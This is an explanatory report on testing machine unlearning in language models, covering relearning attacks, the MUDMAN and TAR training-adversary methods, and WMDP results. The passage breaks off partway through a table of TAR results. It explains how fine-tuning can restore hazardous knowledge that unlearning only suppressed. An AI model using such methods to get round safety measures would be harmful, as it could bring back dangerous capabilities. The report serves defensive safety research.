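# Testing machine unlearning by training a copy of the model to relearn

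## What unlearning claims and why a copy is made to relearn

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing chosen knowledge or skills from a trained machine-learning model. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and a model trained on those data may still reproduce them. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots, developers also began trying to remove copyrighted books and hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data would solve the problem, but it is too expensive for models of this size, so developers edit the finished model instead. Their claim that the edit removed the knowledge is hard to check. One test is to train a copy of the edited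 model on the material the developer wanted removed and see how much of the knowledge returns.

### How a model learns and unlearns

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are millions or billions of numbers arranged in successive layers. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer turns its input into a new set of intermediate numbers, the activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how poor those predictions are. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

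Training lowers the loss step by step. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the output and finds, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and each training step moves all the weights a little way against it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Fine-tuning continues this process from a finished model, using a smaller, chosen body of text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added to them. It is common in attacks on unlearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used it for all the relearning experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*.

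Unlearning uses two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge or skill to be removed, and the retain set represents everything the model should still do well. The basic method raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Reversing the sign of the training step raises the loss, turning gradient descent into gradient ascent. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that under gradient ascent alone, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the outputs became gibberish. The loss has no upper limit, and in the simple classifier the paper analyses, the updates to the weights stay the same size even after the model stops predicting the forgotten answer, so the weights keep drifting for as long as the procedure runs. Developers weigh the benefits of any unlearning method against the damage it does to performance on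 the retain set or general benchmarks, which this report calls disruption.

Four methods recur in the literature. GradDiff (gradient difference) minimises the retain loss minus the forget loss, usually with a factor that balances the two. NPO (negative preference optimization), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the ascent term with a loss that levels off:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

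The fraction compares the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer $y$ with the probability that the original model gave it. As the fraction nears zero, so does that example's effect on training, and the drift slows down. As the constant $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the activations at one layer instead of using the output loss. On forget text, it pushes them towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, and on retain text, it keeps them near their original values. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) groups Circuit Breakers (Zou and colleagues, 2024) with RMU because both disrupt activations inside the model.

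### WMDP and MMLU

Researchers need two scores to show that a method worked, one that should fall and one that should stay the same. For hazardous knowledge, the first is usually WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with RMU, and the paper's conference version contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are proxies because publishing questions on how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the experts who wrote them asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%. The second score is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge.

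Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and compared it, on the smallest, with older methods such as LLMU. In percent:

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 63.7 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 44.7 |

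By these numbers, RMU comes close to the ideal, with biosecurity accuracy near chance and general knowledge almost intact. The MMLU average doesn't show that accuracy fell steeply on virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget set.

The pair is still standard. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) both use the two tests. The latter adds a harsher measure, the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's restrictions) can reach. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice questions do not fully show how much NPO and related methods damage a model's free-form answers, and that they misjudge methods that teach a model to refuse.

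### Suppression and removal

A low WMDP score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge was either suppressed or removed. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights but no longer shows in the outputs, whereas a model must learn removed knowledge anew to regain it. When Li and colleagues designed the benchmark, they reasoned that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference is fair for a model that nobody has tampered with, but it doesn't hold after unlearning, because the procedure aims to lower the score and can do so by disrupting how the model turns stored knowledge into answers. Two models could both score 27% and give similar answers, one because the facts are missing and the other because a few layers scramble them before they reach the output.

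RMU shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a string of text that would make the model answer. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps and failed on the unlearned version after 2,500, although they tried it on just one question from each of two subject areas. Both results suggest removal, but a linear probe can miss knowledge stored in a form it cannot detect. Li and colleagues also wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

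Later work supported this doubt. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and LLMU with simple changes of prompt and reports that accuracy on unlearning benchmarks rose by as much as 1750%. A relative rise that large is possible only from a starting accuracy below about 5.5%, far below chance on a four-option test, so part of it may reflect the model starting to give usable answers again. The paper's stronger evidence is that further training on benign data undid the unlearning and brought the harmful capabilities back. Sondej and colleagues saw much the same in hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method they tried raised the forget loss, but relearning typically brought it back down at once.

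Relearning means fine-tuning an unlearned model so that the removed knowledge or skill returns. It helps distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge because a few training steps on a little data may be enough to restore what is only suppressed, while absent knowledge has to be learned anew. The natural measure is the relearning gap, the accuracy after relearning minus the accuracy just after unlearning. If an unlearned model scores 30% and its copy reaches 58% after fine-tuning, the gap is 28 points. This gap can include both old knowledge resurfacing and new learning from the fine-tuning text, and separating the two was already a problem in the earliest experiments.

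### Two experiments from early 2024

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) re-examined a well-known unlearning success in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that replaced the series' names and places with generic terms. Their measure, Familiarity, used GPT-4 to grade how well the model continued Harry Potter passages, and the "Who's Harry Potter" model scored 77% lower than the original.

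The unlearning held on some of the eight tests. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not bring the knowledge back, and instructing the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter lowered Familiarity less than the unlearning had. Jailbreak prompts gave modest gains, as did placing the opening lines of the first book in the prompt. The unlearning looked weaker when Lynch and colleagues replaced Familiarity, which gives higher scores for the vocabulary that the method had trained away, with trivia questions. The difference between the models was much smaller on two-option questions, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions. Linear probes found the right answers to the easy questions equally well inside both models. The unlearning also caused disruption in neighbouring subjects such as English mythology.

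For the relearning test, they fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books, using either 800 sentences (about 1% of the whole series) or 8,000 (about 10%). With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original Llama-2 baseline. Hu and colleagues later pointed out that the excerpts contained the answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are, so the copy could have learned them during fine-tuning. They instead left every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the fine-tuning text, and the copy still produced the name again. That is much better evidence of suppression, and it is why later tests fine-tune on facts separate from those they ask about.

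Lynch and colleagues tabulated 17 earlier works, only one of which had retrained an edited model to see what returned. That work, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), used a cruder method than fine-tuning to remove a concept. Lo and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small model of 66 million parameters, to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked its neurons (the single units within its layers) by how strongly each responded to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining (two passes through the training data), it was back to 0.915.

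The concept returned in a different part of the network. The last layer had the largest share of neurons responding to place names before pruning, but an earlier layer did after retraining. The neurons that took over tended to be ones that had previously responded to related concepts, though Lo and colleagues warn against inferring a definite link from this. Deleting the parts of a network that carry a concept therefore does not guarantee that the concept won't return.

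The experiment is weaker evidence of what the weights still held than it looks. Lo and colleagues retrained on the full task, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so recovery in two epochs may be little faster than learning from the start. Comparison with a reference model, one trained without the forget data, would have shown whether it was faster. All the models were also small by later standards, but *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) describes a similar revival of pruned concepts in diffusion models, the kind behind many image generators.

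### Who needs the answer

When a developer publishes a model's weights, unlearning protects people only if it removes knowledge rather than suppressing it. Anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them in private, and the developer cannot take them back. Hu and colleagues added that customers of fine-tuning services pose a similar risk, because they can have the provider train the model on data they choose without ever seeing the weights. Li and colleagues said their work on RMU does not address relearning in open models. They argued that a company that keeps its model closed can always apply unlearning last, just before it serves the model.

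Evaluators face the same question when a developer claims removal, usually with a pair of benchmark scores as support. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field to mid-2026, describes a level between suppression and removal, at which the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but not gone. It argues that for hazardous knowledge only full removal is a meaningful defence, meaning that the model matches one retrained without the forget set. None of the method families it reviews meets that standard. Because the standard is so demanding, a developer might settle for making recovery slow and expensive, but that is also a claim about relearning, which only a relearning test can support.

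### Two uses of an adversary copy

An adversary copy is a duplicate of the model's weights that someone trains to regain what unlearning took out. It has two uses.

A training adversary is a copy of the model that the developer uses during unlearning. Every so many steps, the developer forks the main model, which means making a fresh copy from its current weights, and trains the copy on the forget set. The developer then computes the unlearning gradient from the copy's weights and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues, whose MUDMAN method works this way, hypothesize that this helps because ordinary unlearning may leave harmful circuits dormant, where backpropagation cannot reach them, while relearning makes them active again in the copy so that the gradient can reach them.

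A test adversary is a copy of the model used to measure unlearning. An evaluator makes the copy after unlearning has ended and trains it within a relearning budget, which limits the data, steps and settings it can use. Training the copy never updates the main model, and the accuracy the copy reaches is the test result.

The training adversary's failure to regain the forget set is weak evidence that the main model's unlearning removed it. The main model's updates were aimed at that one adversary, with its particular data and learning rate, so a copy that trains for longer or on different text may still relearn the forget set. The adversary also started from an earlier version of the main model, whose weights have since changed, so its failure does not show whether the version the developer is about to release would resist relearning.

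Even a separate test can lose some of its independence. Sondej and colleagues ended every trial with the same relearning stage, and over hundreds of trials a search program adjusted the settings towards those that best withstood it. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it also fits each method to that stage. An independent evaluation needs a relearning run that was not used to choose the settings.

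## How a forked copy guides unlearning, step by step

MUDMAN, short for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization, is a simple example of how a training adversary works. It runs in a single loop, in which the main model also takes a small step to preserve its performance on the retain set. Sondej and colleagues published the loop as pseudocode and as a short program in PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks. The two versions differ in a way that affects what the copy contributes.

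### The loop

Let $\theta$ be the main model's weights and $\phi$ the adversary's. $L$ is the ordinary language-model loss, and $U$ is the unlearning loss, which falls as a model gets worse at the forget set. The accumulator $r$ is a running average of retain-set gradients, with one entry per trained weight, and it starts at zero. The developer chooses three learning rates ($\alpha_{\mathrm{ret}}$, $\alpha_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{unl}}$), a momentum $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and the number $n$ of loops between forks. One loop runs as follows:

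1. If the loop number is divisible by $n$, fork the adversary: $\phi \leftarrow \theta$.
2. Draw a batch $x_r$ from the retain set and a batch $x_f$ from the forget set.
3. Update the accumulator, $r \leftarrow \mu r + (1-\mu)\nabla L(\theta; x_r)$, and take a retain step with the main model, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_{\mathrm{ret}}\, r$.
4. Train the adversary on the forget batch: $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha_{\mathrm{adv}} \nabla L(\phi; x_f)$.
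5. Compute the unlearning gradient at the adversary's weights: $g = \nabla U(\phi; x_f)$.
6. Normalise it: $g \leftarrow g / \lVert g \rVert$.
7. Set to zero every entry $g_i$ whose sign differs from the sign of $r_i$.
8. Apply what remains to the main model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_{\mathrm{unl}}\, g$.

The pseudocode numbers its loops from 1, so followed literally, it creates no adversary until loop $n$. The program counts from 0 and forks the model in its first loop, which must be the intended behavior.

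The method works with any unlearning loss. For most of their experiments, Sondej and colleagues set $U = -L$, which makes step 8 a form of gradient ascent. For the WMDP experiment they used negative entropy, which falls as the predictions spread more evenly over all possible tokens. Both losses use the copy's predictions, since step 5 never runs the main model on forget text.

The accumulator in step 3 supplies the retain step, and its signs later determine which parts of the unlearning gradient are kept. A single batch would be a poor guide for this filtering because it shows only what would damage performance on a handful of texts. The accumulator averages over many batches, and a gradient from $k$ loops ago has weight $(1-\mu)\mu^k$. Starting it at zero makes the first few retain steps small but doesn't affect the signs. Sondej and colleagues tried a similar accumulator for the unlearning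 gradients but dropped it because it used memory without improving the results. They concluded that the method needs an accurate estimate of which weights matter for the retain set but only a rough one for the forget set.

Late in the run, the unlearning gradients shrink and progress slows. Dividing the gradients by their norm keeps the strength of unlearning constant. A single norm is used for all the trained weight matrices, the square root of the sum of their squared norms, because normalising each matrix separately could inflate the gradients of matrices that have little to do with the forgotten material. The mask is applied after the division, so the step that reaches the main model is shorter than $\alpha_{\mathrm{unl}}$ whenever the mask removes anything.

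Step 7 is Disruption Masking, which Sondej and colleagues call their key contribution. To see why it works, consider how the retain loss changes when the main model takes the unlearning step. For a small step, the change is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{ret}} \approx -\alpha_{\mathrm{unl}} \sum_i g_i\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ stands in for the slope of the retain loss along weight $i$. If $g_i$ and $r_i$ have the same sign, their product is positive and that weight's update lowers the retain loss. If the signs differ, the update raises it. With the second kind set to zero, every remaining term pushes the retain loss down or leaves it alone. In practice about half the entries survive.

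Earlier methods, including RMU, let unlearning damage the model and then repair it by training on the retain set. Sondej and colleagues argue that preventing the damage takes less computation, because pre-training has already brought the weights close to their best values and a careless change can take a lot of computation to undo. The protection is only approximate, since the formula holds for small steps and the accumulator describes past batches and slightly older weights. In the WMDP runs, Sondej and colleagues therefore also paused the unlearning updates whenever the retain loss rose more than 0.05 above its starting value, let the retain steps bring it back down, and abandoned any run in which it rose by more than 0.1.

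The program differs from the pseudocode at steps 4 and 5. In the pseudocode, the copy trains on the forget batch, and the unlearning gradient comes from its new weights. The program runs the forget batch through the copy only once, before the training step, and reuses that forward pass for the unlearning loss. The unlearning loss is therefore one step behind the copy's training. This makes little difference when the copy trains for many loops between forks, but on the first loop after a fork, the forward pass comes from a copy that has not trained at all. If $n$ were set to 1, the program would never run the forget batch through a trained copy, and most of the benefit of using a copy would be lost.

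### Dormant circuits

The loop would be simpler if step 5 used the main model's own weights, as GradDiff does. Sondej and colleagues observe that no one had explained mechanistically why a trained copy helps, and they propose a hypothesis about dormant circuits. A circuit is a group of weights that perform a function together, such as recalling a fact. Once a circuit is dormant, meaning it has no effect on the output, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss either, so backpropagation gives those weights a gradient of zero. If they are right, unlearning then stops with the knowledge still stored, unless relearning reactivates the circuit in a copy.

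An invented model with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, makes this concrete. Suppose the model's knowledge is the product $ab$, so that it knows the fact fully when $ab = 1$ and shows no sign of it when $ab = 0$. One can think of $b$ as the stored fact and $a$ as a switch that lets it through to the output. The unlearning loss and its gradient are

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab)^2, \qquad \nabla U = (ab^2,\; a^2b)$$

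and the relearning loss, on which the adversary trains, is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2, \qquad \nabla R = \bigl(-(1-ab)\,b,\; -(1-ab)\,a\bigr)$$

Suppose earlier unlearning has left the main model at $a = 0$, $b = 1$. Its output is zero, so a test of its answers would find no remaining knowledge. The unlearning gradient is $(0, 0)$, so ordinary unlearning stops, leaving $b$ unchanged. But the relearning gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so one adversary step at a learning rate of 0.5 raises the copy's $a$ to 0.5 and restores half the knowledge.

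The table follows the pseudocode's order from there, but omits the separate retain update in step 3 to keep the arithmetic short. The retain signs are also invented, and mean that the retain loss would decrease if $a$ increased or $b$ decreased.

| Quantity | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Main model when the developer forks it | 0 | 1 |
| Unlearning gradient at the main model | 0 | 0 |
| Copy after one relearning step | 0.5 | 1 |
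| Unlearning gradient at the copy | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The same gradient, normalised | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Signs of the accumulator | − | + |
| Gradient after masking | 0 | 0.447 |
| Main model after a step of 0.1 | 0 | 0.955 |

The main model's output is still zero, but $b$ has started to shrink. The change shows up only in relearning, where one step at rate 0.5 now brings $ab$ back to 0.456 instead of 0.5.

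For any unlearning loss that depends on the two weights only through their product, the gradient for $b$ is zero whenever $a$ is zero, because the slope along $b$ equals the slope along the product multiplied by $a$. Normalisation doesn't help, because scaling up a gradient leaves its zero entries at zero. Relearning can still change $a$, because the slope along $a$ contains a factor of $b$, which is intact. An attacker's first training step can therefore restore the fact, even though unlearning could not change $b$ while $a$ was zero.

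The result also depends on the retain signs. With the signs $(+, -)$, the mask would have blocked the entry for $b$ and let through the one for $a$. The main model would have moved to $a = -0.089$ with $b$ still at 1, which changes the output but leaves the stored fact intact. Disruption Masking can therefore block updates to the weight that holds the unwanted knowledge if performance on the retain set also depends on that weight.

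None of this shows that circuits in real language models behave like $a$ and $b$. Sondej and colleagues measured loss and accuracy after relearning, but did not trace any circuit as it went dormant and became active again. They base the first half of the hypothesis on Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that a common form of safety training hides toxic behaviour with small changes to the weights. Not all of Sondej and colleagues' own results fit the hypothesis. In a trial on removing cruel tendencies, the trained copy gave no benefit, which they call puzzling. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a rival account of why knowledge returns, in which fine-tuning reverses only the unlearning that took place after general performance had begun to suffer.

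### Applying the copy's gradient to the original

Step 5 computes a gradient at $\phi$, and step 8 applies it at $\theta$. The subtraction is possible because the two sets of weights have the same shape, but strictly, a gradient describes the slope only at the point where it is computed. The justification for using it at $\theta$ anyway comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models so that they learn new tasks well.

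Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method that MUDMAN adapts, usually shortened to MAML. Their purpose was the opposite of unlearning. They wanted starting weights from which a model could pick up a new task after one or a few training steps on a handful of examples. MAML therefore looks at the loss after a practice step. From the current weights, it takes an inner step

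$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

and then adjusts $\theta$ so that the loss at $\theta'$ falls. Unlearning keeps this structure and reverses the goal, so that the developer looks for starting weights from which training on the forget set achieves little. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took this approach before MUDMAN with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains its adversaries in a nested inner loop.

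Doing this exactly requires differentiating through the adversary's training. If the adversary takes one step on the loss $L$ and the developer then measures the unlearning loss $U$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, U(\theta') = \bigl(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L(\theta)\bigr)\, \nabla U(\theta')$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. The bracket describes how a small change in the starting weights would change the adversary's final weights. If the adversary takes many steps, there is one such bracket for each step, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps.

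First-order MAML replaces the bracket with the identity. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) explains that the method treats the adversary's steps as constants, as if moving the starting weights by some amount would move the end point by the same amount. This leaves $\nabla U(\theta')$, the gradient at the trained weights. The developer can train the copy with any standard optimiser, compute one gradient at the result and pass it to the original model's optimiser, as MUDMAN does in steps 4, 5 and 8.

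In the two-weight model, the shortcut misses part of the benefit of lowering $b$. At $a = 0$, $b = 1$, differentiating fully through the adversary's step gives the exact gradient $(0.375, 0.5)$, whereas the shortcut gave $(0.5, 0.25)$. The signs agree, but the exact gradient is larger along $b$ than along $a$. Lowering $b$ weakens the stored fact and also slows the adversary's recovery of $a$, because the slope along $a$ contains $b$ as a factor. The shortcut counts only the first effect. After normalising and masking, the exact gradient would have lowered the main model's $b$ to 0.92 instead of 0.955.

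Finn and colleagues found that the approximation barely changed accuracy. They compared the two versions on MiniImagenet, a test in which a model learns to tell five new classes of image apart. With one example per class, the first-order version reached 48.07% accuracy and the full version 48.70%. With five examples, they reached 63.15% and 63.11%. These differences are well within the margins of error, and leaving out the second derivatives made the network computation about a third faster. The researchers tentatively attribute the similar accuracy to their networks being almost linear over short distances, which would make most second derivatives close to zero.

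Nichol and colleagues compared the exact gradient with the first-order version by expanding both for small learning rates, using the same kind of loss for the inner and outer steps. After one inner step, the exact gradient contains the ordinary training gradient and two correction terms, which reward starting weights from which learning on one batch also helps with another. The first-order version keeps the ordinary gradient but only one of the correction terms. Because the two terms are equal on average, it has half the correction and points in a similar direction. The analysis holds only while the learning rate times the number of steps is small, so it poorly describes an adversary that trains for a long time. It would even miss the useful part of the two-weight example, where the gradient for $b$ grows with the square of the copy's step, because the expansion keeps only the first power.

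*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the missing term as an error in the gradient and derives conditions under which it does not harm convergence. The result concerns MAML's original objective, which is to make learning easy.

Sondej and colleagues have some indirect evidence from unlearning that the term dropped by the shortcut matters little. That term would reward the main model for making the adversary's training steps less effective. They tried to produce this effect directly, for instance by silencing the activations that feed into a layer so that its weights would receive no updates during relearning. These techniques did worse than plain backpropagation, which they read as consistent with Finn and colleagues' finding that second derivatives add little. However, the experiments tested hand-built ways of blocking the relearning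 updates, so they do not show how MUDMAN would perform with the exact gradient.

### Why the copy goes stale

Standard MAML updates the main model only after the inner loop has finished training its copies. MUDMAN updates the main model on every loop and keeps training the same adversary from one loop to the next, until the developer forks a new one. Sondej and colleagues chose this approach because it worked better in their early experiments. It also lets them train one adversary for many steps.

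The drawback is that the two models drift apart between forks. The copy continues training from the weights it took at the last fork, but it doesn't receive the main model's later unlearning updates. Its gradients therefore indicate how to break the unwanted circuit as it was at that fork. If the main model has since lost part of that circuit, or come to depend on other weights for the same knowledge, the gradients may target the wrong weights. Normalisation makes this worse because it gives an outdated gradient the same length as a fresh one.

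The two-weight model goes wrong in this way if the developer never forks again. With the same settings as in the table, including the retain signs, the copy is at $a = 0.75$, $b = 1.125$ after the second loop. Its $b$ has risen because relearning pushes both weights up, while the main model's $b$ has fallen to 0.900. By the fourth loop the copy has almost fully relearned the fact, and its gradient hardly changes from then on. That gradient lowers the main model's $b$ by about 0.058 per loop, whatever the current value of $b$. On the eighteenth loop $b$ passes zero. Further updates do harm because they rebuild the fact with a negative $b$, which an attacker can use as well as a positive one by making $a$ negative too.

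Forking again at this point corrects the direction of the unlearning gradient for $b$. The new copy starts from the main model's slightly negative $b$, so its training step makes $a$ negative and the gradient changes sign. Given the signs of the retain gradients in this example, the mask then blocks the update to $b$, and $b$ does not keep falling on that loop. In a real model, re-forking likewise starts the adversary with all the unlearning done so far, and its next round of training reactivates whatever the main model still holds.

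Sondej and colleagues tested an extreme case of staleness. To save computation, they used no adversary and located the unwanted circuit only once, by summing gradients over all or part of the forget set in the original model before unlearning. They then applied this fixed gradient repeatedly, still masking it with up-to-date retain gradients. This worked about as well as the full method at first but fell behind later in the run, apparently because the circuit it described was out of date. The early success fits the dormant-circuit hypothesis, since they had computed the gradient while the circuit was still active. It also suggests that a copy can be useful without being perfectly current.

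Frequent forking also has a drawback, because every fork discards the copy's training. A fresh copy has the same weights as the main model, so any circuit that is dormant in the main model is also dormant in the copy. The first gradients after a fork may therefore miss the weights that the adversary is meant to expose, until a few training steps have reactivated them. A good value of $n$ gives the copy enough time to relearn but replaces it before the main model has moved far away. The right value depends on how fast each model moves, and so on $\alpha_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{unl}}$. In the searches that maximised forget loss, Sondej and colleagues tuned $n$ automatically, along with the learning rates and the momentum.

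### What the loop costs

The program needs five forward or backward passes per loop. The retain batch takes one forward and one backward pass through the main model. The forget batch takes one forward pass through the copy and two backward passes, one for the adversary's training step and one for the unlearning gradient. GradDiff needs four passes for the same two batches, so the adversary adds one. Following the pseudocode exactly would take a sixth, because the copy would have to process the forget batch again after its training step. When the unlearning loss is the negative of the ordinary loss, the two backward passes give the same gradient with opposite signs, so the developer can skip one.

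MUDMAN needs little extra memory because it trains only some of the weights. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose first weight matrix determines which of its neurons become active. Sondej and colleagues changed only these first matrices or, in newer designs with a separate gating matrix, the gating matrix. Changing other parts of the model tended either to contribute less to unlearning or to cause more disruption. The researchers suspect that the first matrices work best because they can turn a neuron off completely, after which backpropagation can no longer update the weights leading into it or out of it. If so, the inactive neurons would also hinder an attacker trying to retrain the model.

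Since the remaining weights never change, the main model and the adversary can share them. The program doesn't create a second model. It stores two versions of each trained matrix and switches between them, so a fork copies only those matrices. Besides the model itself, it has to hold the adversary's version of the trained weights, their gradients and the accumulator:

$$\text{memory} = \text{size of model} + 3 \times \text{size of trained weights}$$

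If the trained matrices made up a fifth of the model, the total memory would be 1.6 times the model's size. Training all the weights with plain gradient descent needs about twice the model's size, because it stores both the weights and their gradients. MUDMAN therefore uses less memory if it trains less than a third of the model. The formula doesn't count the activations, which the program must keep until the second backward pass on the forget batch finishes.

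The published runs were short. Sondej and colleagues allowed 120 passes for unlearning Llama-3.2-1B in the forget-loss searches and 480 in the WMDP experiment, or 24 and 96 loops at five passes per loop. The WMDP search ran 300 trials in about 20 hours on a single Nvidia L40 GPU, roughly four minutes per trial including relearning. Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion weights, was the largest model they tried.

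## Choosing the design of the training adversary

A developer who builds a training adversary has to decide how long to train the copy and on which text, how many copies to use, which weights to change, and which loss the main model should use against the copy. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from MUDMAN, TAR and a method that preceded both. The experiments differ widely in scale, which explains some of the apparent disagreements between their results.

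### From task blocking to TAR

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make a published model useless for one chosen harmful task. An attacker gains nothing by downloading the model if fine-tuning it on a few examples works no better than fine-tuning a network with random weights. In their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), the adversary is an inner loop that fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps. An outer loop then changes the starting weights to raise the harmful-task loss, averaged over those steps, and lower the loss on a desired task. To keep the adversary strong, the outer loop also trains the adversary's learning rate and output layer to lower the harmful-task loss.

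"Self-Destructing Models" tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The aim was to stop attackers from fine-tuning the model to identify gender, while keeping it able to identify professions. The pronouns were first replaced with "they", because otherwise even a randomly initialised network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The attacker then had 50 trials to find the best fine-tuning settings. However many examples the attacker had, the blocked model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialised network. An older method, which reverses the gradient of a classifier attached to the model without fine-tuning a copy, had no apparent effect on the attacker's results. With MLAC, an inner loop of 16 steps was enough against attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps.

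Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion weights. TAR has two stages. The first installs an initial safeguard called Random Mapping, which pushes the activations for each forget-set token towards a random vector assigned to that token, while ordinary training on the retain set limits the disruption. The second stage repeats these steps 750 times:

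1. Choose an attack at random from a fixed set and fine-tune the current model with it for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along the way, such as every fourth step, compute the gradient of the opposing loss and add it to a running total.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and compute the gradient of the retain loss.
4. Update the main model with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

The objective is

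$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}\,L_{\mathrm{ret}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after fine-tuning, $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ for the opposing loss and $L_{\mathrm{ret}}$ for the retain loss. TAR uses the same first-order shortcut as MUDMAN. Taking gradients at several points of one attack also avoids running a separate attack of each length.

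The retain loss adds the ordinary language-model loss on retain text to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the second stage. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the activation term helped preserve general ability. Sondej and colleagues saw no improvement from a similar term, but they used the retain loss to measure disruption and thought capability benchmarks might still reveal a benefit.

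TAR also computes the opposing loss on forget text that the attack has not trained on. Tamirisa and colleagues did this because Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning performs worse without properly held-out batches. MUDMAN saves computation by using the same forget batch to train the copy and to compute the opposing loss, but its gradients may then partly reflect what the copy has just learned from that batch.

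### TAR's results and what they cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity. The attacks usually ran for 500 steps and varied in their data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. For each subject, the table gives WMDP accuracy before the attacks and the average accuracy after them. The last column gives MMLU accuracy before the attacks for the biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity versions, in that order, excluding the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. All values are percentages.

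| Method | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 67.3 / 68.2 / 68.2 |
| Max Entropy | 33.2 → 65.8 | 50.0 → 45.7 | 28.7 → 41.7 | 65.0 / 67.5 / 66.5 |
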